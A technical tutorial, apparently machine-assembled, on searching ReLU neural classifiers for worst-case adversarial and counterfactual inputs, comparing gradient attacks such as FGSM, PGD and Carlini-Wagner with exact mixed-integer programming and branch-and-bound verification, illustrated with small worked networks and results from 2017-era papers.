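# Finding worst-case and counterfactual inputs to neural classifiers with mixed-integer programming

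## Classifiers, perturbation sets and two ways to search them

A neural classifier is a trained function that assigns one of a fixed list of labels to an input, such as a digit to a scanned image, or "approve" or "refuse" to a loan application. Very small changes to an input can change the label. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described this in image classifiers in 2013, and researchers call the altered inputs adversarial examples. Learning how a classifier behaves at its worst requires searching for such inputs, and there are two families of search methods. Gradient attacks follow the slope of the network's error from a starting point. They are fast and run on networks of almost any size. Exact methods write the network as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and pass it to a solver that can rule out large groups of inputs at once.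 Nearly the same program can find the smallest change that would have led a classifier to approve a loan application it refused.

### From input to label

An input $x$ is a list of numbers, such as pixel intensities between 0 and 1. The network computes one raw score per label, the logits $z_1(x), \dots, z_K(x)$, and predicts the label with the highest:

$$C(x) = \arg\max_i z_i(x).$$

Many classifiers then apply the softmax function, which turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1. Softmax preserves their order, so the logits alone determine the prediction. If $y$ is the correct label, the margin of a wrong label $j$ is $m_j(x) = z_j(x) - z_y(x)$. The classifier is wrong if any of these margins is positive. Below, $m(x)$ is the largest margin.

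The networks in question consist of layers of ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Starting from $h^0 = x$, layer $l$ computes

$$h^l = \max(0,\; W^l h^{l-1} + b^l),$$

where the weights $W^l$ and biases $b^l$ no longer change after training. The last layer leaves out the maximum and outputs the logits. Everything here except the maximum is linear. Convolutions are linear too, and so is batch normalisation once training is over, as Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, point out, so the description covers many ordinary image classifiers.

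For any given input, some ReLUs are on and the rest are off. This list of ons and offs is the input's activation pattern, and within one pattern the network is simply linear. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2023), in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, show why. Once the pattern is fixed, a ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero, which amounts to multiplying layer $l$ by a diagonal matrix $\Omega^l$ with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The layers then multiply out into one map, $z(x) = Tx + t$, with

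$$T = W^L\, \Omega^{L-1} W^{L-1} \cdots \Omega^1 W^1.$$

The inputs that share a pattern of on and off units form a polyhedron, a region with flat faces, because each unit's state imposes a linear inequality on the input. The network's slope can change at a face, but its output stays continuous.

So a ReLU classifier is piecewise linear, and each piece is easy to search by itself, but there can be too many pieces to search one by one. A network with $n$ ReLUs has up to $2^n$ activation patterns. Not all of them occur (three ReLUs acting on a two-dimensional input divide the plane into at most seven regions), but Huchette and colleagues also describe a network with a single input and four ReLUs per layer that has $4^L$ linear pieces after $L$ layers.

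### Three search problems

A search needs a perturbation set $S(x)$, which contains the allowed inputs. Usually, each coordinate can change by at most $\epsilon$, which limits the $L_\infty$ distance from $x$, and pixels must stay within their valid range. Other options are to limit the sum of the absolute changes ($L_1$), the Euclidean distance ($L_2$) or the number of changed coordinates ($L_0$).

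The first problem asks for the worst input in the set:

$$\max_{x' \in S(x)} m(x').$$

A positive answer means that the set contains an adversarial example. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) replaces the margin with the training loss $L(\theta, x', y)$, where $\theta$ is the network's weights and biases. For the usual cross-entropy loss this is $\log(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{m_j(x')})$. With two labels, the loss rises exactly when the margin does, so both versions have the same solution. With ten labels, the solutions can differ. If all nine wrong labels score just below the correct one, the loss is about 2.3 and the input is still classified correctly. If one wrong label scores 0.5 above the correct one and the others score far lower, the input is misclassified but the loss is only about 1. The margin also suits a solver better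 because it is piecewise linear, while the loss contains exponentials.

The second problem drops $\epsilon$ and asks for the nearest input with a different label:

$$\min_{x'} d(x', x) \quad \text{subject to } C(x') \neq y.$$

The value of the second problem is the minimum distortion. A method that solves the first problem can also solve the second by repetition. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) did this in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*. They kept track of one distance at which an adversarial example was known and a smaller one below which there was provably none, then tested distances in between until the gap was under 0.001.

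The third is the loan applicant's problem. The label is now a chosen one, $t$, and the change has to be something the person could actually do:

$$\min_{x' \in F(x)} \text{cost}(x, x') \quad \text{subject to } C(x') = t.$$

The set $F(x)$ excludes impossible changes, such as becoming younger, and the cost can weigh one kind of effort against another. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, use the looser condition that the label must change, which is equivalent for a two-label classifier.

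A made-up classifier with one input, two labels and three ReLUs shows how far apart the answers can be. Let the given input be $x = 0$, and let the wrong label's margin be

$$m(x) = \max(0, x+1) + 5\max(0, -x-1) - 10\max(0, -x-2) - 4.5.$$

At $x = 0$ the margin is −3.5 and the prediction is correct. The margin rises slowly to the right, reaching −0.5 at $x = 3$ and zero at $x = 3.5$. To the left, it falls to −4.5 at $x = -1$, rises steeply to 0.5 at $x = -2$, then falls again. The worst input within distance 3 is therefore $x = -2$, and the nearest change of label is just past $x = -1.9$. If $x$ is a quantity that a person can only increase, neither input is permissible, and the smallest permissible change that flips the label is just over 3.5.

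A search can also be targeted, looking for one particular wrong label $t$, or untargeted, accepting any label other than $y$. The best untargeted answer is the best of the targeted ones, so one can run a separate search for every wrong label and keep the closest result. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) recommends this for attacks because a single untargeted run is often less accurate, though it takes less computation.

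### The gradient attacks of 2014 to 2017

The simplest attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, approximate the loss near $x$ by a linear function, so that a small change $\delta$ adds about $\delta \cdot \nabla_x L$. If no coordinate may move by more than $\epsilon$, this sum is largest when every coordinate moves by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its own gradient's sign:

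$$x' = x + \epsilon\, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which requires a single backward pass through the network. It is exact for logistic regression, a linear model. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, Goodfellow and colleagues used it to raise such a model's error rate from 1.6% to 99% on the task of telling handwritten 3s from 7s.

For a deep network, the quality of the step depends on the linear approximation, which is exact only within one activation pattern. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test in which the FGSM step left the original linear region, and the network was markedly less linear in that direction than in a random one. FGSM with $\epsilon = 3$ fails on the toy classifier because the slope at 0 points right, so the step jumps to $x = 3$, where the margin is −0.5.

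Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\big(x^k + \alpha\, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^k, y))\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ moves the result back to the closest point of the perturbation set, which for an $L_\infty$ limit means clipping each coordinate. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point in the set, run until the loss levels off, and repeat from other random points. They did this 100,000 times for each of five images. The runs ended at local maxima spread widely across the set, yet the final losses clustered tightly and had no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. These results are good evidence of how high a loss gradient methods can reach, but weaker evidence of the highest loss in the set, and they concede that isolated,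 much higher maxima might exist.

In the toy classifier, a PGD run with small steps ends at $x = 3$ if it starts anywhere to the right of −1, which is two thirds of the set. Starting points in the other third lead to the adversarial example at −2, so a few restarts are enough. An MNIST image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and in that many dimensions the starting points that lead to a particular adversarial example may fill so small a share of the set that no practical number of restarts will hit one.

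Carlini and Wagner attack the second problem, the nearest adversarial example, in its targeted form. The condition $C(x') = t$ is awkward for gradient descent, so they replace it with a penalty on the logits that is zero once the target label has caught up with every other:

$$f(x') = \max\big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; 0\big).$$

They then minimise $\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c\, f(x')$. To keep pixels between 0 and 1 they write $x' = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh w + 1)$ and search over $w$, which may take any value. Each step is

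$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \nabla_w\big(\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c\, f(x')\big),$$

with a method called Adam adjusting the step size $\eta$ as it goes. The constant $c$ sets the balance. If it is too small the search stays near the original image and the label never changes, and if it is too large the search rushes to the target label with little regard for distance. Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest $c$ that works, with 20 rounds of binary search and 10,000 gradient steps in each, and they add random starting points near the image.

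The attack works better when its penalty uses logits. Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalties, and cross-entropy, the one that earlier work had suggested most, did worst. Its gradient averaged about $2^{-20}$ around the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example, so no single $c$ could suit the whole path between them. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) reports that, on a small image classifier, the attack succeeded every time with the logit penalty and 88.62% of the time with a penalty on softmax outputs or cross-entropy. When the loss is practically zero, its gradient is too, so the attack has no useful search direction.

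Whatever loss they use, all three attacks are limited by relying on the gradient, which gives the slope of the current linear patch but not of the patches beyond it. PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack stop at a local optimum, where every small step makes their objective worse, and this may not be the best optimum. FGSM may not reach even a local optimum, because it takes one step and never checks where it landed. An attack that succeeds can also return an adversarial example that is farther away than necessary. In the toy classifier, the Carlini-Wagner attack started at 0 moves right and returns an adversarial example at about 3.5, although the nearest one is to the left, just past −1.9. Carlini, Katz and colleagues found the same problem in a real network when they compared the attack's results with provably nearest examples. In the worst cases, gradient descent had begun by moving away from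 the nearest example. A small first step in the right direction would have fixed this, but random first steps did not help much.

When an attack fails, there may be no adversarial example, or the search may have stopped at a poor local optimum, and the output looks the same in both cases. This made defensive distillation look far more robust than it was. The defence, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attack later found adversarial examples for every image they tried.

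### Linear programs and branch and bound

The exact approach starts from the fact that a single patch is easy to search. A linear program maximizes a linear function of real variables subject to linear equations and inequalities. Any point that no small permitted step can improve is the best point overall. Finding the worst margin of one wrong label within one activation pattern and an $L_\infty$ perturbation set is a linear program, since the logits, the conditions for the pattern and the limits on the input are all linear there.

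A single program can cover all patterns if it has a binary variable for each ReLU, which is 0 when the ReLU is off and 1 when it is on. Constraints called big-M constraints tie the ReLU's output to this variable. The result is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). Solving MILPs is NP-hard in general, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

The first tool against this is the LP relaxation, the linear program that remains when the binary variables may take any value from 0 to 1. Every solution to the original problem is still allowed, so the relaxed maximum is an upper bound on the true one. If the optimal relaxed solution sets every binary variable to 0 or 1, it is also optimal for the original problem, as *Projective Splitting Algorithms for Integer Linear Programming Part 1* (2014) notes for integer programs in general.

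For the toy classifier within distance 3, the relaxed maximum is 4.5, while the true maximum is 0.5. The relaxation reaches 4.5 at $x = -2$ by setting the first ReLU's binary variable to 1/6 and the second's to 5/6, so that both are partly on. In the actual network, one of the two is always off. The input $x = -2$ is still an adversarial example, because the actual network gives it a margin of 0.5.

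Branch and bound, which Land and Doig invented in 1960 according to the survey *Operational Research* (2023), removes the remaining gap by splitting the problem into cases. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) sets out the procedure for neural networks. Adapted to find a maximum, it tracks two numbers: the highest margin any input has reached so far, and the highest bound among the cases still open. The true maximum lies between them. The solver picks an open case and splits it in two, for instance by fixing one ReLU as on in one part and off in the other. It computes a bound for each part and tries inputs from each on the real network. It discards any part whose bound is no higher than the best margin found, since that part cannot contain a better input. As the search continues, the best margin can only rise and the highest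 bound can only fall, and the solver stops when they meet or differ by less than a set tolerance.

In the toy classifier, one split is enough. If the first ReLU is on, then $x \geq -1$, the other two must be off, and the margin is at most −0.5. The solver discards that half. If the first ReLU is off, then $x \leq -1$, the second is on, and the relaxation now gives exactly 0.5.

| Stage | Best margin found | Bound on all inputs in the set |
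|---|---|---|
| FGSM or PGD from $x = 0$ | −0.5 | none |
| LP relaxation of the whole set | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| After splitting on the first ReLU | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first row is there because a solver can start from a gradient attack's result. Any actual input gives a valid first number, as Bunel and colleagues point out, and a high value found early lets the solver discard more cases. However, a gradient attack cannot supply the bound.

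Someone who only wants to know whether an adversarial example exists can stop sooner, either at the first positive margin or once every open case has a bound below zero. Sometimes no splitting is needed at all. Bunel and colleagues use a small network that outputs $-|x_1 + x_2|$ for inputs between −2 and 2, and set out to prove that the output stays above −5. The LP relaxation gives a lower bound of −4, which settles it. (Their text prints −3, but the input (2, 2) already gives −4.)

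At the other extreme, the solver may have to split on every ReLU. Each remaining case then has a single activation pattern and is an ordinary linear program. The number of patterns is finite, so the procedure always finishes, but there can be so many that it takes hopelessly long. How often this happens depends on the bounds and the solver. Vidal and Ferry report that general MILP solvers have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s through the combined effect of better algorithms and hardware.

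A complete method is one that, given enough time and exact arithmetic, either finds an adversarial example in the perturbation set or proves that there is none. Branch and bound on the full program is complete, and so is Reluplex, the verifier that Carlini, Katz and colleagues used. Bunel and colleagues show that Reluplex is a special case of branch and bound. It also splits a ReLU into an "on" case and an "off" case, but it first tries to repair a ReLU whose values are inconsistent, and splits only those it has repaired too often. Tjeng and colleagues note that under a time limit a complete method resolves only some of its inputs, though a longer limit will resolve more. For an unresolved input, a branch-and-bound solver can still report the worst margin it has found and a bound on how much worse the margin could be. A failed gradient attack gives only the worst margin it has found, so it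 can't prove that there is no adversarial example.

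## Writing a trained network as a mixed-integer program, 2017

Branch and bound can search a network only once it has been written as linear constraints on real and binary variables. Five groups published essentially the same encoding between May and December 2017. In *Deep neural networks and mixed integer linear optimization*, the journal version of one of these papers, Fischetti and Jo (2018) acknowledge that others had proposed the model independently and "almost at the same time". The groups were asking different questions, but the same encoding works for all of them because only the objective and a few extra constraints change.

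### Five groups and their questions

With self-driving cars in mind, Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017), in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, wanted a single number for how much sensor error a classifier tolerates on any input that it recognises with confidence. Their program treats the original input as a variable too, so the constraints have to describe the network twice. The solver looks for the two inputs closest together in $L_1$ distance such that, at the first, the softmax probability of label $m$ is at least $\alpha$ times that of any other label and, at the second, at least $k$ other labels score as high as $m$ or higher. Without some condition on the first input, an original on the border between several labels could make the answer zero. Softmax contains exponentials, but the ratio of two softmax outputs is $e^{z_m - z_i}$, so the condition can be written as the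 linear constraint $z_m \geq z_i + \ln \alpha$. For a game-playing network with 15 hidden units, the tolerated change rose from 0.15 at $\alpha = 1.1$ to 1.27 at $\alpha = 1.7$. One highway-driving network with 70 hidden units took 37 minutes, even with the search running 360-fold in parallel.

Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, asked whether a network can ever produce an output in some forbidden set, a question familiar from software verification. The mixed-integer program for this question needs no real objective, since it only has to establish whether a solution exists. Their main example was a controller with 48 ReLUs that balances a pole on a cart by pushing left or right. The solver proved three of the four properties they thought the controller should have. For the fourth, it found in under a second a state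 near the left end of the track in which the controller pushes the wrong way. Solving time depended heavily on the question. For example, two queries about the same controller for a swinging two-link arm took 3 seconds and 47 seconds.

Thiago Serra and colleagues wanted to count a network's linear regions. Each region corresponds to a setting of the binary variables, so one can count regions by listing the program's solutions. Huchette and colleagues note that solvers generally have to list the solutions one at a time, which makes the approach impractical for large networks. They also note that a 2023 paper slightly corrected the formulation.

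*Verifying Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng and Tedrake, 2017), the first version of the *Evaluating Robustness* paper, computes the minimum distortion. Carlini, Katz and colleagues had tested one distance after another. Tjeng and Tedrake instead made the distance the objective, which guides the solver's search and finds the nearest adversarial example in one solve. On a digit classifier with 72 ReLUs, their median solve took 19 minutes and the slowest took 11 hours. The median for Reluplex on a network of the same size was two to three days, according to Guy Katz, one of its developers. Even in the ten slowest solves, the best example after five minutes was within 10% of the optimum, and the solver spent most of the remaining hours proving that no example was much closer.

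They also tried a more natural set of perturbations, all blurred versions of an image. Each blurred pixel is a weighted average of the 25 pixels around it, with the same weights everywhere, so the new image is linear in the weights and the program barely changes. The median solve time for the 72-unit network fell to 4.9 seconds. A blur that produced the wrong label existed for fewer than half of the 4,500 pairs of an image and a wrong label, and a few images kept their correct label under every blur.

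The fifth paper, *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs* (Fischetti and Jo, 2017), describes two uses for the method. The first is finding adversarial examples, and the second is finding the input that maximises a chosen hidden unit's output, which researchers do hoping to learn what the unit responds to. In a network with 24 ReLUs, the solver found each of these maximising inputs and proved it optimal within a second, but the inputs showed no recognisable pattern. A preliminary gradient method often failed to find any input that activated the unit, because a ReLU's gradient is zero while it is off, which leaves the search without a direction.

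### One ReLU as four inequalities

Only the maximum in each ReLU needs special treatment. For this derivation, let $x$ be the number entering one ReLU and $y = \max(x, 0)$ the number leaving it. Suppose we know that $l \leq x \leq u$ for every input in the perturbation set.

If $u \leq 0$, the unit is always off and the program can simply say $y = 0$. If $l \geq 0$, it is always on and $y = x$. Neither case needs a binary variable. The remaining case, $l < 0 < u$, is an unstable ReLU. Kronqvist (2024), in *Building upon MIP and "classical" optimization techniques*, starts from the statement that one of two things must hold:

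- the unit is off, with $x \leq 0$ and $y = 0$, or
- the unit is on, with $x \geq 0$ and $y = x$.

A binary variable $a$ picks the alternative. The constraints that belong only to the other alternative then get just enough slack to have no effect. After the redundant lines have gone, this is left:

$$y \geq 0, \qquad y \geq x, \qquad y \leq u\,a, \qquad y \leq x - l(1 - a), \qquad a \in \{0, 1\}.$$

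When $a = 0$, the third inequality gives $y \leq 0$ and the first gives $y \geq 0$, so $y = 0$. The second then requires $x \leq 0$. The fourth becomes $0 \leq x - l$, which holds because $l$ is a lower bound on $x$. When $a = 1$, the fourth inequality gives $y \leq x$ and the second gives $y \geq x$, so $y = x$. The first then requires $x \geq 0$. The third becomes $y \leq u$, which holds because $y = x$ and $u$ is an upper bound on $x$. At $x = 0$, both values of $a$ are allowed and both give $y = 0$.

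The 2017 papers differ in the details. Cheng and colleagues use six inequalities, two of which follow from the other four. Lomuscio and Maganti use a binary variable that is 1 when the unit is off. Fischetti and Jo split the input into a positive and a negative part, $x = y - s$ with $y, s \geq 0$. Adding the same amount to $y$ and $s$ leaves $x$ unchanged, so an input of 0.1 could be $0.1 - 0$ or $0.6 - 0.5$. They therefore add a binary variable that forces one of the two parts to be zero. Aftabi, Moradi and Mahroo (2024), in *Feed-Forward Neural Networks as a Mixed-Integer Program*, list this as a separate, extended formulation. With the same bounds, however, substituting $s = y - x$ gives back the four inequalities above.

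The choice of bounds matters more. These are big-M constraints, and the name comes from the habit of using one large constant $M$ in place of both $u$ and $-l$. Lomuscio and Maganti use a single "sufficiently large" $M$. Cheng and colleagues compute a separate $M$ for each unit, and Tjeng and Tedrake keep $l$ and $u$ apart. With whole-number values of $a$, all of these describe the same network, but their LP relaxations are different. To see what the relaxation allows, multiply the third inequality by $-l$ and the fourth by $u$, then add them. The variable $a$ cancels and leaves

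$$y \leq \frac{u\,(x - l)}{u - l}.$$

Together with $y \geq 0$ and $y \geq x$, this describes a triangle with corners at $(l, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. The true ReLU runs along its two lower edges. Tjeng and Tedrake point out that the triangle is the smallest convex region containing the ReLU between $l$ and $u$, so no linear constraints on $x$ and $y$ alone can be tighter for given bounds. Tighter bounds shrink the triangle, and later formulations improved on it by using the unit's separate inputs.

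### Layers, pooling and distances

Each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, so bounds on the outputs also bound those inputs. Kronqvist gives an example with two ReLUs in a row. The first receives $5x_1 - 4x_2 + 3$, where $x_1$ lies between −10 and 10 and $x_2$ between −5 and 5, so its input lies between −67 and 73 and its output between 0 and 73. The second receives −2 times that output plus 50, which lies between −96 and 50. Both ReLUs are unstable, and encoding the whole network takes eight inequalities and two binary variables, plus the limits on $x_1$ and $x_2$.

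Many image classifiers also contain max-pooling units, which output the largest of several numbers. Average pooling is linear and needs nothing new. For $y = \max(x_1, \dots, x_m)$ with $l_i \leq x_i \leq u_i$, Tjeng and Tedrake give each candidate its own binary variable, and exactly one of them must be 1:

$$y \geq x_i, \qquad y \leq x_i + (1 - a_i)(U_i - l_i), \qquad \sum_i a_i = 1.$$

Here $U_i$ is the largest upper bound among the other candidates. If $a_i = 1$, the two inequalities give $y = x_i$, and the first, applied to every candidate, ensures that $x_i$ is the largest. If $a_i = 0$, some other candidate is the chosen maximum, so $y$ cannot exceed $U_i$. The second inequality then has no effect, because its upper limit on $y$ is at least $U_i$. A candidate whose upper bound is no higher than another's lower bound can never be the only maximum, so the program can leave it out. Cheng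 and colleagues instead break a maximum of four numbers into maxima of two.

Let $x^0$ be the given input and $x'$ the altered one. An $L_\infty$ perturbation set restricts $x'$ to a box whose constraints are already linear: $x^0_j - \epsilon \leq x'_j \leq x^0_j + \epsilon$ and $0 \leq x'_j \leq 1$ for every pixel $j$.

When the aim is the nearest adversarial example, the distance moves into the objective and the program gains constraints that require the wrong label. Absolute values are not linear, but they need no binary variables here. For $L_1$, each pixel gets an extra variable $\delta_j$:

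$$\min \sum_j \delta_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \delta_j \geq x'_j - x^0_j, \quad \delta_j \geq x^0_j - x'_j.$$

The constraints only say that $\delta_j$ is at least the size of the change. Since the solver is minimising, it never makes $\delta_j$ any larger than that. For $L_\infty$ a single variable $t$ takes the place of all the $\delta_j$, and the objective is $\min t$. For $L_2$ the objective is

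$$\min \sum_j (x'_j - x^0_j)^2,$$

which needs no extra variables but is quadratic. The result is a mixed-integer quadratic program. Commercial solvers accept it, and Tjeng and Tedrake report that its performance was comparable to that of the linear versions. The number of changed pixels, $L_0$, is different again. It needs a binary variable for every pixel, to record whether that pixel has changed.

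### A worked network with two inputs

A small invented classifier is enough to show the entire program. It has inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, and its two ReLUs see only the difference $d = x_1 - x_2$:

$$h_1 = \max(0, d), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, -d).$$

The three logits are

$$A = 0.55, \qquad B = h_1 + 2h_2, \qquad C = 0.4 - h_2.$$

At the given input $(0.6, 0.5)$ the difference is 0.1, so $h_1 = 0.1$ and $h_2 = 0$. The logits are 0.55, 0.1 and 0.4, and the prediction is A, which is correct. Each input may change by up to $\epsilon = 0.2$. Then $d$ can be anything from $0.4 - 0.7 = -0.3$ to $0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5$, which gives bounds of −0.3 and 0.5 for the first ReLU and −0.5 and 0.3 for the second. With B as the wrong label, the program is:

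$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise} \quad & h_1 + 2h_2 - 0.55 \\
\text{subject to} \quad & 0.4 \leq x_1 \leq 0.8, \quad 0.3 \leq x_2 \leq 0.7, \\
& h_1 \geq 0, \quad h_1 \geq x_1 - x_2, \\
& h_1 \leq 0.5\,a_1, \quad h_1 \leq x_1 - x_2 + 0.3(1 - a_1), \\
& h_2 \geq 0, \quad h_2 \geq x_2 - x_1, \\
& h_2 \leq 0.3\,a_2, \quad h_2 \leq x_2 - x_1 + 0.5(1 - a_2), \\
& a_1, a_2 \in \{0, 1\}.
\end{aligned}
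$$

Logit C needs no constraint of its own. It never exceeds 0.4, so wherever B overtakes A it has overtaken C as well.

This network is small enough to solve by hand. If $d \geq 0$, then $B = d$, which is at most 0.5. If $d \leq 0$, then $B = -2d$, which is at most 0.6. The optimum is therefore $d = -0.3$, and the only permitted input with that difference is $(0.4, 0.7)$. The logits at that input are 0.55, 0.6 and 0.1, so the classifier is wrong by a margin of 0.05.

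A gradient attack that starts at the given input moves away from the adversarial example, because near $(0.6, 0.5)$ the second ReLU is off and B rises only as $d$ rises. FGSM and PGD both end at $(0.8, 0.3)$, where $B = 0.5$ and the margin is −0.05. PGD with random starting points finds the adversarial example only when it starts where $d$ is negative, a region that covers about 28% of the box.

The solver does not even have to branch. In the LP relaxation, the triangle formula gives

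$$h_1 \leq 0.625\,(d + 0.3), \qquad h_2 \leq 0.375\,(0.5 - d),$$

and therefore

$$B \leq 0.5625 - 0.125\,d.$$

The right-hand side is largest at $d = -0.3$, where it equals 0.6. The relaxation therefore shows that B cannot exceed 0.6 for any input in the box, and the input $(0.4, 0.7)$ reaches this bound. Since $a_1 = 0$ and $a_2 = 1$ there are whole numbers, the relaxed solution is also a solution of the original program.

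That depends on the bounds. If both units used a single $M$ of 0.5, the relaxed maximum would be 0.9. With $M = 1$ it would be 1.65, and a solver that only split and relaxed would have to solve seven linear programs instead of one to cover all four combinations of $a_1$ and $a_2$. Bounds that are too narrow are worse, because they make the answer wrong. If the second ReLU had an upper bound of 0.2 instead of 0.3, the constraints would exclude every input with $d < -0.2$. The highest remaining value of B would be 0.5, and the solver would report a proof that no adversarial example exists.

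To find the minimum distortion, we minimize $t$, which must be at least as large as the change in each input, and add the constraint $h_1 + 2h_2 \geq 0.55$. If $d$ decreases from its starting value of 0.1, B ties with A at $d = -0.275$. This is a drop of 0.375, which takes a change of 0.1875 in each input. If $d$ increases, they tie at $d = 0.55$, which takes a change of 0.225 in each input. The minimum distortion is therefore 0.1875, at $(0.4125, 0.6875)$, where any further step in the same direction changes the label. The same point is nearest in $L_2$, at a distance of about 0.265. In $L_1$ the distance is 0.375 however the change is split between the two inputs.

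The network and the box of radius 0.2 are the same as before, but this question, unlike the previous one, requires the solver to branch. At the original input, the relaxation can set both binary variables to one half, which allows $h_1 = 0.25$ and $h_2 = 0.15$ and makes $B = 0.55$. Its lower bound on the distance is therefore zero. The solver then splits on the first ReLU. If that unit is on, then $d \geq 0$ and $B$ cannot exceed 0.5, so there is no solution. If it is off, then $d \leq 0$ and the second unit must be on, so $B = -2d$ and the smallest distance is 0.1875.

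### Handwritten digits: 24 to 70 hidden units

Fischetti and Jo tested the practical limits of this formulation on five networks they trained on MNIST, with three to six hidden layers and 24 to 70 hidden units in total. The networks were 93–96% accurate, which is poor for this task. For each network, they used the commercial solver CPLEX to find the smallest $L_1$ change to each of 100 training images that would make the network classify the digit as a chosen wrong one, with the wrong digit's logit at least 20% above all the others. They ran the solver on a four-core notebook and stopped each run after 300 seconds.

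They ran everything twice, using two versions of the model. In the basic version, the solver worked out its own bounds for the units. For the other version, they first tightened the bounds by solving smaller mixed-integer programs, one unit at a time.

| Hidden units (layers) | Solved, basic | Solved, tightened | Mean time, basic | Mean time, tightened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 (3) | 100% | 100% | 1.0 s | 0.6 s |
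| 48 (6) | 97% | 100% | 48.2 s | 7.5 s |
| 46 (4) | 64% | 100% | 158.5 s | 12.1 s |
| 54 (5) | 24% | 98% | 263.0 s | 43.9 s |
| 70 (5) | 7% | 67% | 290.9 s | 171.1 s |

A run counts as solved if the solver found the smallest change and proved that it was the smallest. On the largest network, tighter bounds raised the share of solved runs from 7% to 67%. They also cut the average gap between the size of the best change found and its proven lower limit from 72% to 11%, counting solved runs as zero.

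The basic model did far worse on the network with 46 units than on the one with 48, which had narrower layers, so the number of units does not explain the difficulty by itself.

The times exclude the tightening, which took 4,913 seconds for the largest network. It had to be done only once, because these bounds depend on the range of pixel values and not on the image, so all 100 runs could share them. When Fischetti and Jo stopped each bound calculation after one second, the tightening took 73 seconds and the solver still finished 57% of the runs. Accepting an answer within 1% of the best also helped. With the quicker bounds and an hour per run, only 11 of the 100 runs on the largest network failed to get that close, against 81 with the basic model.

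Somewhat larger networks, with 104 and 186 hidden units, took an hour or more. Seven years later, Kronqvist gave a rule of thumb that the plain big-M encoding works well up to a few hundred units.

In the 24-unit network, changing two or three well-chosen pixels was often enough to produce the wrong digit. The $L_1$ objective tends to produce such sparse changes because the logits are linear within one activation pattern, so the smallest total change usually falls entirely on the few pixels that affect them most. In this experiment, each pixel could also change fully from black to white. When Fischetti and Jo limited the change to 0.2 per pixel, which adds one linear constraint for each, the solver had to change more pixels. They count this ease of adding conditions as a main advantage over earlier attacks. The two-or-three-pixel result may not hold for larger or more accurate classifiers,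 since this network misread 7% of ordinary test images.

### Starting the solver from an attack

Fischetti and Jo point out that a feasible solution is easy to find here, unlike in many scheduling or routing problems with big-M constraints. Running the network on any input within the limits gives the output of every unit and the value of its binary variable, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. (If a unit's input is exactly zero, either value works.) These values satisfy all the constraints, because the constraints describe what the network computes, and the objective value is the real margin at that input. Lomuscio and Maganti had already proved that the program has a solution exactly when some permitted input produces a permitted output.

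Fixing the binary variables first may leave no input that fits them. In the worked example, setting both units to "on" requires $d \geq 0$ and $-d \geq 0$, so only inputs with $d = 0$ fit.

This is why a solver can start from a gradient attack's result. In the worked example, the failed attack's input $(0.8, 0.3)$ gives $h_1 = 0.5$, $h_2 = 0$, $a_1 = 1$, $a_2 = 0$ and a margin of −0.05. The solver can then discard any case whose bound is −0.05 or lower. When minimizing distortion, only a successful attack helps, because that program requires the wrong label and $(0.8, 0.3)$ doesn't have it. A successful attack gives the solver an upper bound on the minimum distortion.

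Fischetti and Jo proposed this combination of gradient descent and exact search but did not test it. Cheng and colleagues started their solver from a known solution, which they found with smaller integer programs instead of a gradient attack. They first looked for one input that the network classified with enough confidence, then solved for the smallest damaging change to that input alone. They started the search over all inputs from that input and change.

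## Telling the solver which wrong label to look for, 2017 to 2026

In the worked network only B could overtake A, so the program could specify B as the wrong label. A digit classifier has nine wrong labels for every image, and often any of them will do. The condition is then that the first wrong label outscores the correct one, or the second does, and so on. A linear program cannot in general express this "or", because all its constraints must hold together. Its solutions therefore form a convex set, meaning that if two points satisfy the constraints, so does every point on the line between them.

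The logit vectors that count as misclassifications do not form a convex set. Suppose A is the correct label and the logits of A, B and C are (0.6, 1, 0) at one point and (0.6, 0, 1) at another. Both points are misclassified, but their midpoint, (0.6, 0.5, 0.5), is classified correctly. This is why, as *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks* (2022) notes, a single linear program cannot encode misclassification. Requiring the correct label $y$, or a chosen label $t$, to have the largest logit takes $K-1$ inequalities that must all hold, where $K$ is the number of labels. Requiring some label other than $y$ to have the largest logit takes either several programs or extra binary variables.

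### One target at a time

The simplest method picks one wrong label $t$ and maximises the logit difference $z_t - z_y$ over the perturbation set. Solving this program for each of the $K-1$ wrong labels covers the untargeted case. To find the minimum distortion, each program minimises the distortion and constrains the logits instead of maximising their difference.

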